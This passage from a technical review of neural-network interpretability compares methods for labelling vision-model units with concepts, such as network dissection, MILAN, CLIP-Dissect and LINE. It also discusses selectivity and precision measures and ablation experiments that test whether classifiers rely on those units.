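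On Broden, the exact search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. Beam search with a quick estimate took about two minutes.

### Letting the user choose the concepts

Even an exact search can't return a concept that nobody has marked in the images. In a 2025 paper, La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the hand-drawn outlines with an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which takes any list of words the user writes and assigns each pixel to the word that fits it best. The usual search then finds a formula. If the result looks wrong, the user can add words and run the search again.

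One unit seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, but the data set had no label for either, and the search returned "trade name" with an IoU of 0.093. After the missing words were added, the search returned a formula that included them and had a higher IoU. Adding an unhelpful word does little harm because the search leaves out words that don't improve the score. But a user who keeps adding words until the score rises is also fitting the description to the data, which can happen with longer formulas too.

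The approach is most useful for networks whose subject the standard data sets don't cover. La Rosa and Gilpin tested it on 2,048 units of the bird-species network described earlier, a ResNet-50. For the highest activations, they compared three sources of marked regions:

| Source of the marked regions | IoU | Precision | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human outlines, on photographs of scenes | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
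| Segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary, on birds | 0.029 | 0.674 | 0.033 |
| Open-vocabulary model, on birds | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.131 |

The fixed vocabulary produced labels such as "bird" and "animal". Most of what activates these units is part of a bird, so precision is high, but each unit responds to only a minority of the bird pixels in the collection.

A study with 100 participants also shows why people can be poor judges of such labels, since it is hard to object to the label "bird" when every picture shows a bird. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the open-vocabulary formulas 4.30 for relevance to the task, the fixed vocabulary 2.59, and the human outlines of scenes 1.51. But when asked whether the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions, they rated the fixed vocabulary highest, at 3.83 compared with 3.32 for the open one.

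### Describing the active regions in free text

Hernandez and colleagues' program MILAN writes a short description of each unit in words instead of a formula. To train it, they collected descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven networks. Three people described each unit after seeing the 15 photographs that activated it most, with the activation regions marked. A captioning model then learned to predict what people would write about a new unit's regions.

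The most probable description is often too general, so MILAN favours descriptions that people rarely use for other units. It chooses the description d with the highest value of:

```
log p(d | regions) − 0.2 × log p(d)
```

The first probability is how likely a person is to describe these regions with d, and the second is how likely a person is to use d for any unit. Suppose "animals" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.1, and "grass near animals" has 0.05 and 0.001. "Animals" is the more likely description of these regions, but MILAN chooses "grass near animals" because its score is higher (−1.61 versus −2.07).

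In tests on four networks, each left out of training in turn, MILAN's descriptions were closer to what people wrote than network dissection's labels were. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, and network dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25.

MILAN's mistakes are harder to spot than an odd formula because they read like ordinary captions. Its description of the unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. It described another unit as "noodle dishes", where a person had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". Sometimes it described something outside the highlighted region, such as "athletes" for a unit that was active on the crowd. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) add in *CoSy* that MILAN's dependence on its own collection of descriptions limits its use on other kinds of task.

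### What is lost when a map becomes one number?

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, need neither marked regions nor human descriptions of units. They rely on CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, which can score how well any text fits a whole picture. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a collection of photographs and a list of possible labels, such as the 20,000 most common English words.
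2. Use CLIP to score every word against every photograph.
3. Run the photographs through the network and average each of the unit's activation maps, which leaves one number per photograph.
4. Pick the word that best fits the photographs with the highest averages, with a penalty for words that fit many other units too.

This took less than 4 minutes for five layers of a ResNet-50, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over 4 hours for network dissection. The drawback comes from the third step. In this small example, L marks a lamp and B a bed, and the two units have different maps for the same photograph:

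```
photograph     unit 1       unit 2

. . . L        0 0 0 8      0 0 0 0
. . . L        0 0 0 8      0 0 0 0
B B B .        0 0 0 0      8 0 0 0
B B B .        0 0 0 0      8 0 0 0
```

With a threshold of 4.5, unit 1's activation region covers exactly the lamp, so its IoU is 100 percent with "lamp" and zero with "bed". Unit 2's region covers two of the six bed entries, so its IoU is 33 percent with "bed" and zero with "lamp". Network dissection can distinguish the two units using this one photograph.

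Each map has an average of 16 / 16 = 1. CLIP's scores for "lamp" and "bed" are also the same for both units, since they describe the whole photograph. Neither the averages nor the scores show which object activated which unit. If the averages also agreed on every other photograph, both units would get the same label. To separate the two words, the method needs photographs that contain a lamp without a bed or a bed without a lamp.

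Averaging also combines the strength of a unit's response with the size of the region that activates it. In a 14 by 14 map, a single value of 8 on a small lamp adds only 0.04 to the average, while a faint value of 0.1 everywhere gives an average of 0.1, so the photograph with the faint response would rank higher. Using the maximum would fix this but would still discard the location.

Oikarinen and Weng say the main limitation of their method is that it doesn't use where in an image a unit activates. They found that this makes simple patterns harder to identify, though the method still often works. In a check of 500 randomly chosen units, the labels were a good match for 65.5 percent on average. The method can also name things that none of the photographs show. With a photo collection that contained no dogs, it found the right breed for 46 of the 118 dog outputs of an ImageNet classifier,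 so those labels can't have come from image regions showing the breed.

Researchers can still look at a unit's activation map after labeling it. But the label was never tested against the map, so a unit labeled "bed" may activate strongly on the lamp without affecting the label's score.

### Testing labels with new pictures

Two methods from 2026 keep the single number but choose the pictures more carefully. One of them, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model uses the scores so far to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average response to them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the best three concepts, and the highest-scoring concept becomes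 the label.

On average, the winning label for 25 percent of units came from the language model rather than the class names. One unit's early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", but pictures of "weightlifting" activated it more strongly. In a test with generated pictures, a picture of LINE's label had a 95 percent chance of activating the unit more than an unrelated picture, compared with 84 percent for CLIP-Dissect. The test used the same image generator as LINE. When LINE used a different generator, its results fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

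LINE works less well for polysemantic units. Once one concept scores well, the language model tends to propose variations on it, so the search may never find a second thing that activates the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest keeping several high-scoring concepts as the label.

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, deal with objects that often appear together. For each of a unit's top photographs, they find the most similar photograph that activates the unit less than average. They then remove what the two have in common. If a and b are the lists of numbers that a CLIP model gives for the two pictures, each scaled to length 1, the adjusted version is:

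```
a − γ (a · b) b
```

The dot product a · b measures how similar the pictures are, and γ sets how much to remove. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for "web" and the second for "spider". A picture of a spider in its web might be a = (0.6, 0.8), so "spider" would be the better label. If the contrasting picture shows only a spider, b = (0, 1), the dot product is 0.8. With γ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0), and "web" becomes the better label.

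This example is based on a real feature from a sparse autoencoder. Methods that used only its top pictures labeled it "spider" or "garden spider", while the contrastive method labeled it "spider web", which activated it more strongly. The contrastive method also works on ordinary convolutional units after averaging their maps. For 200 units in a ResNet-50, pictures generated from its labels reached an average of 34.4 percent of each unit's maximum activation, compared with 31.1 percent for CLIP-Dissect's labels.

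Removing too much can make a correct label wrong. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrasting pictures showed other animals in similar surroundings, and the label changed from "elephant" to "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant". The problem was worse for photographs of skin lesions, where the two sets of pictures were so alike that full removal erased much of the useful information.

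Comparing pictures that contain one thing without the other can partly make up for not knowing where in an image the unit responds, but only if the collection includes such pictures. If every web in the collection has a spider, the pictures can't show whether the unit responds to the web or the spider, but an activation map still might.

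## Is a unit that matches a concept a detector of it?

A detector of a concept has to respond when the concept is present and not when it is absent. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its IoU with a concept is above 0.04, but a unit can pass that threshold even if it misses most of the concept and activates mostly on other things. Gale and colleagues tested units of this kind and concluded that they are not object detectors.

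### Hits and false alarms

Once a researcher has chosen a threshold for a lamp unit, every photograph falls into one of four groups:

| | Unit activates | Unit does not activate |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph has a lamp | hit | miss |
| Photograph has no lamp | false alarm | correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of lamp photographs that activate the unit. The false-alarm rate is the share of lampless photographs that activate it, and specificity is the share that do not. Precision is the share of activating photographs that contain a lamp. Lowering the threshold can raise the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but never reduces either, so judging the unit requires both.

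### Four measures of selectivity

Gale and colleagues tested whether different measures of selectivity give consistent results for the same units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then analysed 233 units in the last convolutional layer, 2,738 in the first fully connected layer and 2,239 in the second. Units in the fully connected layers have no activation map, but they can still respond to one class more than to others.

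The strictest measure is localist selectivity, which requires every image of a class to activate the unit more than any image outside the class does. Some of the same researchers had earlier found such units, which they also call "grandmother cells", in small recurrent networks trained to recall a series of words, but they found none in AlexNet.

The second measure is precision among the 60 images that activate a unit most. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in 2014, using phrases written by workers. Gale and colleagues use ImageNet's labels instead, so a unit's precision is the largest share of its 60 images that belongs to one class. In the second fully connected layer, 14 units had a precision above 0.9.

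Class-conditional mean activity selectivity compares averages. It comes from *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), which adapted it from neuroscience. If μ is the unit's mean activation for its preferred class and ν is its mean for all other images, the formula is:

```
(μ − ν) / (μ + ν)
```

The result is 0 if the two means are equal and 1 if nothing outside the class activates the unit. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 units, about two thirds of those analysed, scored above 0.9.

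Units easily reach such high scores because most images don't activate a typical unit at all, which keeps ν low. Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 40 for lamps. Of 700,000 photographs without lamps, 1 percent activate it at 80 and the rest don't activate it, so ν is 0.8. The score is 39.2 / 40.8 = 0.96, even though 7,000 of these photographs activate the unit twice as strongly as the average lamp. The 2018 paper warns of a different weakness, that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score.

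The last measure, informedness, takes both kinds of error into account:

```
informedness = hit rate + specificity − 1 = hit rate − false-alarm rate
```

Informedness is 0 for a unit that activates equally often with and without the object, and 1 for a perfect detector. Gale and colleagues tried every class and threshold for each unit and kept the highest value.

### A butterfly unit with 98 percent precision

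Unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer shows how far the measures can disagree. It has a top-60 precision of 0.98 for Monarch butterflies, a mean-activity selectivity of 0.92 and a maximum informedness of 0.82. The 2014 study counted a unit as a detector if its precision was above 0.75, so by that rule it is a Monarch detector. Gale and colleagues report what happens at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Share of Monarchs that activate the unit | Share of activating images that are Monarchs |
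|---|---|---|
| High enough to admit only the top 60 images | 5% (59 of 1,241) | 98% |
| The one with the highest informedness | at least 82% | less than 1% |

The high threshold gives almost no false alarms but misses 95 percent of the butterflies. The low threshold finds most of them, along with a far larger number of other things. No threshold finds them all, because 72 Monarch photographs don't activate the unit at all.

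Gale and colleagues describe the last figure in the table as a false-alarm rate of over 99 percent, but it is 1 minus precision. The false-alarm rate in the usual sense is at most 18 percent, because the informedness is 0.82. Their other figures imply a precision of at least 1.2 percent at this threshold, slightly more than they report. At that precision, the unit would still be wrong nearly every time its activation exceeds the threshold.

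Other units were no better as detectors. The highest informedness in the study was 0.91, for another Monarch unit, and at its best threshold most of the images that activated it were again of something else. Gale and colleagues also counted how many images of a class activate a unit more strongly than every image outside the class. For the best unit, this was 8 percent of the class.

In a separate experiment, five or six volunteers looked at 100 pictures generated to activate each unit and judged whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 percent of the volunteers said yes for 4.3 percent of units in the last convolutional layer, compared with 59.3 percent in the output layer, where each unit is trained to respond to one class. Even when volunteers agreed on what the pictures showed, it did not always match the class with the highest mean activation. For one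 convolutional unit, everyone saw dogs and the most activating photograph showed a retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

### Three bus units

AlexNet's butterfly units did not come from network dissection, so they say little about the units that method selects. Gale and colleagues therefore also examined units that Zhou and colleagues had called detectors in three other networks. They chose buses because ImageNet has three bus classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus), and took the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each network:

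| Network | Top-60 precision | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images | Mean-activity selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | 0.00 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on Places365 | 0.27 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 |
| VGG-16, trained on Places365 | 0.53 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 |

On average, all three units respond more to buses than to other things. But none reaches the 0.75 precision that the 2014 study required, and none of the first unit's top 60 images is labelled as showing a bus. These were the best bus units available, so weaker ones are unlikely to do better on this test. Still, three units for one object are a small sample from networks with hundreds of labelled units.

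### The airplane unit

Bau and colleagues give a more favourable example, the airplane unit of their VGG-16 (unit 150, with an IoU of 9.0 percent). They tested it on ImageNet photographs, which the network had not been trained on, and classified a photograph as an airplane if the highest value in the unit's activation map was above 23.4. This rule separated ImageNet's two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane", from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

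Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and specificity. It converts directly into informedness:

```
informedness = 2 × 0.856 − 1 = 0.71
```

That is lower than the Monarch unit's 0.82, and Gale and colleagues reject that unit as a detector. The comparison is not quite fair, because AlexNet's training labels included Monarchs. But it shows that the two groups disagree more about how much separation a detector needs than about how well units separate images.

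Balanced accuracy gives airplanes and other images equal weight, however rare airplanes are. The following illustration shows what this can hide. Assume that the hit rate and specificity are both exactly 85.6 percent (Bau and colleagues report only their average) and that the two airplane classes make up 2 in 1,000 images. Among 100,000 images:

```
airplanes            200      × 85.6%  =     171 activate the unit
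other images      99,800      × 14.4%  =  14,371 activate the unit

precision = 171 / (171 + 14,371) = 1.2%
```

About 99 of every 100 activations would therefore be false alarms. With the same unit and the same threshold, precision depends entirely on how common airplanes are:

| Share of images with an airplane | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 86% |

The same unit would seem a fairly good detector in a collection of airport photographs. Its precision in ImageNet is low partly because each class there makes up only about one image in a thousand. To reach 50 percent precision in ImageNet with the same hit rate, the unit would have to stay inactive on 99.8 percent of other images.

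A unit can be a poor airplane detector and still give the network useful evidence of airplanes. This unit's activation raises the odds of an airplane about sixfold (0.856 / 0.144), and later layers can combine that evidence with the values of many other units. Those layers also receive the unit's actual value, not just whether it exceeds a threshold the researcher picked.

### Are labels for whole images a fair test?

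Both groups tested convolutional units with labels that describe a whole photograph, although these units respond to regions within it. This could make the units look worse than they are. If a photograph labelled "traffic light" has a bus in the background, a bus unit's correct response to the bus is counted as a false alarm.

Unlabelled objects can't explain most of the false alarms, though. In the airplane illustration, about 7,100 of the 14,371 false alarms would have to contain an unlabelled airplane for precision to reach 50 percent. Unlabelled airplanes would then appear in 7 percent of all ImageNet photographs, even though most of these focus on one main object of another kind. Incomplete labels can't explain the misses either, since a photograph labelled "school bus" does show a bus.

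A more serious problem is that the class may be the wrong concept. Gale and colleagues think that unit 1199 responds to some unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If the feature were, say, an orange and black pattern, the unit might detect it well, and false alarms for "Monarch" on other orange and black animals would be correct detections of the pattern. The test shows that "Monarch detector" is a bad name for the unit, but the unit may still detect something else.

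A test based on whole-image labels can also overstate how well a unit detects a concept. The check on unit 150 uses only the highest value in the map, wherever it occurs, so a unit that responded to runways or open sky could pass it too. The IoU of 9.0 percent is better evidence on this point because it compares locations, but it is a modest score. If precision and the hit rate were equal, each would be 16.5 percent, so most of the activation region would lie outside the airplanes and the region would miss most airplane pixels.

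### How strict should the standard be?

Gale and colleagues admit that the meaning of "object detector" is "a terminological point" and describe two standards. The strict one requires the unit to separate images of the object perfectly from all others, as a localist unit does. The looser one requires an activation threshold that most images of the object exceed, and most images that exceed it must show the object. Gale and colleagues accept that someone might defend an even lower standard, but they think the term implies more than finding 8 percent of a class without error.

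The looser standard requires precision and the hit rate to both be above 50 percent, which means IoU must be above one third. Network dissection's usual cut-off is 0.04, and the best example units that Bau and colleagues show reach about 0.3. These scores count pixels rather than images and apply to one fixed threshold, so a unit might do better at another. But units that barely pass the cut-off are far below the looser standard.

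How often a unit misses its concept also depends on the threshold. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) searched Google Images for each unit's label and measured how many of the resulting images, and how many images of other things, activated the unit. It describes the labelled units as having high recall (a high hit rate) but relatively low precision. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) makes a similar comparison at several cut-offs, from any activation above zero to 80 percent of the unit's maximum. A low cut-off favours recall, whereas the top-60 threshold for the Monarch unit favoured precision. Reporting both rates at several cut-offs is therefore more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

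On this evidence, it is safer to say that most labelled units match their concept better than chance and better than they match other listed concepts. Calling them detectors implies an accuracy that the published tests don't support. However, the case against detectors is incomplete, because Gale and colleagues examined only a few of the units that network dissection had labelled, and nobody can rule out a good detector for a concept that has no label.

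### Which measures expose a wrong label?

A measure can also give a high score to the wrong name. The pet unit from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* is an example. In a collection of six images, it activates on the two dogs and the cat but not on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo.

| Label | Precision | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
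| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The paper's own table has the first two columns the other way round. It uses "recall" for what this report calls precision, and "precision" for what this report calls the hit rate. This is because the paper treats the label as a prediction of when the unit will activate, and the unit's activations as the ground truth. Other researchers treat the unit as a predictor of the concept. Both conventions are legitimate, but readers who miss the switch will draw the opposite conclusion from the same number.

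The paper turns the example into two tests for any measure. Both start from the best label for a unit:

1. In the missing-labels test, delete the label from a random half of the images that have it. This imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "dog" for the pet unit.
2. In the extra-labels test, add the label to random images until twice as many have it. This imitates a name that is too broad, such as "animal".

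A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. The researchers tried 18 measures on units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90 percent of units in every test. Five passed: IoU, the closely related F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Here are some of the results for real units:

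| Measure | Name in the paper | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Hit rate | Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Average of hit rate and specificity | Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| Difference between mean activations | MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

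Precision fails because it only takes into account images that activate the unit, so extra labels on other images can't lower it. This undermines the most common check on a label, in which people look at a unit's top images and say whether the label fits. Bau and colleagues' 2017 comparison of automatic and human labels used this kind of check.

The third row shows the measure Bau and colleagues used for the airplane unit. In the illustration with 100,000 images, deleting the label from half of the 200 airplanes would leave the hit rate at 85.6 percent and lower specificity by less than 0.1 percentage points. Balanced accuracy would hardly change, but IoU counted over images would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 percent. The 85.6 percent is therefore good evidence that the unit separates airplanes from most other things, but poor evidence that "airplane" is a better name for it than a narrower term.

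Mean-activity selectivity was not among the 18, but it has the same weakness as the difference between means. If half of the Monarch images lost their label at random, the mean for those still labeled would stay about the same, and the roughly 620 unlabeled ones would barely raise the mean for the 720,000 other images. For unit 1199, the score would fall from 0.920 to about 0.918.

The problem also affects tests that use generated pictures. *CoSy* generates pictures of a label and measures how often they activate the unit more than ordinary photographs do. On output units of a ResNet-18, whose correct labels are known, the average score was 0.98 for the right label and 0.47 for random ones. But the random labels were mostly unrelated to the right one, which makes them easy to reject. Some of the ordinary photographs may also show the concept without being counted as examples of it. *Evaluating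 Neuron Explanations* points out that tests of this kind therefore use measures that missing labels hardly affect, and so favour names that are too narrow.

Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. IoU passes them, which makes it a reasonable way to choose between "pet", "dog" and "animal" but does not justify any particular cut-off. In another comparison, on units whose correct labels were known, correlation ranked right labels above wrong ones more reliably than IoU did. This is probably because IoU reduces every activation to a yes or no, and no single threshold works well for all units.

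### Asking people about more than the top images

If judging the top images measures only precision, people should judge images from the whole collection, but that is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people check every image for one label would cost about $600. Checking a small random sample doesn't work for rare concepts, because the sample may contain no examples.

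They solved this with importance sampling. They first used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to estimate roughly which images show the concept. They then sampled mostly images that matter for the correlation, such as those that both activate the unit strongly and probably show the concept. To correct for this uneven sampling, they gave less weight to images that were more likely to be sampled. This cut the number of judgements by a factor of about 30.

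The second difficulty is that raters make mistakes, about 13 percent of the time in a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard". For a concept that appears in 50 of 50,000 images, that error rate would produce about 6,500 wrong yeses and only 44 right ones. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the votes with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is. If the prior is 1 percent and two raters both say yes, the probability is:

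```
0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 31%
```

A majority vote would have counted the concept as present. Using SigLIP's guess for each image as the prior cut the cost by a further factor of about five. The whole study cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

It compared five labelling methods on 100 units from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, with 90 images and two raters for each label. The average correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of its labelled concept was 0.19 for the best method, 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and about 0.12 for the other three. A correlation of 0.2 means the concept's presence accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in a unit's activation. Rating errors probably lower these figures, but a SigLIP-based estimate for the best method on the ResNet-50 was still only 0.24.

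Network dissection was left out of the human study because it scored 0.12 on the ResNet-50 in the automatic comparison that selected the five methods. That comparison may be unfair to it, because Broden lacks many of the animal species that a network trained on ImageNet has to recognise. Oikarinen and colleagues say the method might do better on networks trained on scenes. The comparison may also be unfair because the winning method was the only one designed to fit a unit's full range of activations.

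### How certain is a label?

Even a good measure gives only an estimate, because researchers compute it on a limited collection of images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far the estimate can be from the value on all images of the same kind. For IoU, the relevant number is not the size of the collection but the number of images in the union, meaning those that activate the unit, show the concept or both. With 95 percent confidence for every concept on the list at once, the margin of error is:

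```
√( ln(2 × number of concepts / 0.05) / (2 × images in the union) )
```

With Broden's 1,197 concepts and 1,000 images in the union, the formula gives a margin of 7.3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the usual cut-off of 4 percent. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 54,000 images in the union. The formula covers the worst case, so the actual error is usually smaller. It also assumes that each image is an independent random draw and counts once, whereas network dissection adds up pixels. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so scores based on Broden's millions of pixels are less certain than scores based on as many independent samples would be.

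Rare concepts are harder for some measures than for others. In simulations with a concept that appears in 1 of 1,000 images, estimates of the hit rate were much less accurate than estimates of precision or IoU, because so few images contain the concept. (In this paper, the same three researchers use "recall" for the hit rate, the reverse of their earlier usage.)

Yan and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a label depends on the particular images in the collection. They draw 100 new collections of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and label the unit again with each one. They report the most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 of the 100 runs, so a unit whose label is doubtful gets more than one.

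On a ResNet-50, network dissection gave more stable and concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, whose labels included "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that information about location may explain the difference. A stable label can still be wrong, because a bias in the collection or the concept list affects every run.

They prove a lower limit on the probability that the reported set contains the right concept, but only if the right concept is on the list and its true score is higher than every other concept's by a fixed margin. A unit that responds to a pattern without a name fails the first condition, and a polysemantic unit that responds equally to dog faces and cupcakes fails the second.

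## Does the classifier rely on its concept units?

A unit can match lamps closely without affecting the classifier's answer. Its activation is computed from earlier layers, and its influence depends on how much weight later layers give that activation, which may be almost none. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses the neuroscience term "projective field" for what a unit affects, which network dissection does not measure.

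The usual way to measure a unit's influence is ablation, which means setting the unit's output to zero at every position and recording how much worse the network does. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes two alternatives: mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a data set, and interchange ablation, which replaces it with the unit's output for a different image. The rest of the network is normally left unchanged. Networks can often recover their accuracy after losing many units if they are retrained, so retraining would not show how much the original network relied on the unit.

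### Selective units seemed no more important than others

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested whether the units that respond mostly to one class are the ones a network needs. They used a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero, measured how much the error on test images rose, and compared that increase with the unit's mean-activity selectivity.

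On the digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, selective units were no more important than the rest.

A second set of experiments suggested that networks that classify new images well depend less on any one unit. Morcos and colleagues shuffled the labels of some training images, so that a network could learn those labels only by memorising them. Networks trained this way lost accuracy faster as units were removed. The researchers also trained 200 networks on correct CIFAR-10 labels, and the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. They warn that methods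 based on highly selective single units "may be misleading".

This result applies only indirectly to concept units because, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge, they measured selectivity for classes and not for features such as trees. Suppose trees appear in 150 of 365 scene classes and activate a unit equally in each, with a mean of 10. Compared with any one of these classes, the mean over the other 364 is 149 × 10 / 364 = 4.1. The unit's class selectivity is then (10 − 4.1) / (10 + 4.1) = 0.42, even if it responds perfectly to trees.

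### Counting the damage class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides most of a unit's effect. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one scene class by 23 percentage points and leaves the other 364 classes unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 23 / 365 ≈ 0.06 points.

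Researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, removed one unit at a time, and measured the accuracy for each class on held-out images. Unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Without it, overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy for "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and for "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. More than half of the units in the layer lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points when removed.

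Some of those losses could be due to chance. Each class had 200 test images, so a 10-point drop is only 20 images, and the worst of 365 changes in accuracy would look large even if removing the unit had random effects. But random effects should produce gains as large as the losses, and the gains were slight.

Zhou and colleagues also compared removing units with removing random directions. They rotated the layer's values so that each new coordinate was a mixture of units, set one coordinate to zero, and rotated back. This harmed recognition of the worst-hit class less than removing a single unit did, which suggests that the network depends on particular units and is not just sensitive to missing information in general.

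The two sets of findings are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy more for the class that the unit affected most. Removing units with a higher IoU also tended to reduce accuracy more for the most affected class, although the link was weaker.

The concepts a unit matches also help predict which class will be harmed most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict this class from a unit's IoU with every concept, using units from three networks. On units from two other networks, the model was correct 39 percent of the time. Guessing uniformly among the 365 classes would be correct 0.3 percent of the time, but that is a weak baseline if some classes are the most harmed for many units.

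Removing units in groups had a larger effect. Zhou and colleagues selected units one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had a negligible effect.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

In 2020, Bau and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, trained on Places365. For the class "ski resort", they proceeded as follows:

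1. Set each unit to zero on its own and measure how far the accuracy for ski resorts falls on the training images.
2. Rank the units by this fall.
3. Set groups of units to zero together and measure accuracy on validation images, which played no part in the ranking.

The accuracy for a single class is balanced accuracy, so guessing gives 50 percent. The four highest-ranked units match snow, mountains, houses and trees.

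| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy makes the loss look smaller than it is. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the drop from 81.4 to 53.5 percent means that the share of ski resorts it recognises falls from about 63 percent to about 7 percent.

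The damage was concentrated in ski resorts, but other classes must have lost accuracy too. Average accuracy over the 365 classes fell by 0.7 points, which adds up to about 256 points in total, and one class can lose at most 100. We would expect losses in other classes if the units respond to things such as snow and trees that appear in many scenes.

The last row shows that 20 units, 4 percent of the layer, are nearly enough to separate ski resorts from all other scenes. They are far too few to tell the other scenes apart, though the 2.1 percent accuracy is still above the 0.27 percent expected from guessing.

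The ski resort result holds across the 365 classes as a whole. Removing the 20 units most important to a class lowered its accuracy to an average of 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues conclude that the units' detection of objects "is not spurious" and that it breaks scene recognition into simpler problems.

### Are the important units the ones that match concepts?

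Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by how much damage their removal causes, regardless of how well they match a concept, so the experiment shows that each class depends on a few units but not that those units are concept units. To relate importance to concept matching, they counted the classes for which each unit ranks among the four most important. Across the 365 classes, the average is almost three classes per unit. Units that were important to many classes tended to have a higher IoU with their best concept than units that were important to one class or none.

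One plausible reason is that people have names for the things that help to identify many scenes, such as trees. A pattern useful for only one scene may have no name on the list.

But part of the link could arise because the maximum possible IoU is low for concepts that cover very few pixels. A unit that responded perfectly to a small object found in only one kind of scene would therefore get a low score. This limit is less likely to affect objects that appear in many scenes.

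Strong activation is also an imperfect guide to which units matter for a class. Melander and colleagues studied a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and estimated how much each unit adds to or subtracts from the score of the network's top label, which they call the unit's contribution. A unit may activate strongly and still lower that score. They then used one sparse autoencoder to find groups of units that tend to contribute together and another to find groups that tend to activate together.

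For each of the 1,000 classes, they took the group most correlated with the class and removed its highest-weighted units. The network lost its ability to recognise the class after fewer removals when groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activations. For the spider class "black widow", removing the top 2 percent of units greatly reduced accuracy but left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected units, the network could recognise black widows but little else.

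The contribution method has an advantage in this comparison because it uses information about the same output that ablation then measures. Still, the result extends the ski-resort pattern to a different architecture with object labels. The same approach worked less well in a vision transformer.

### What zero means to the layers above

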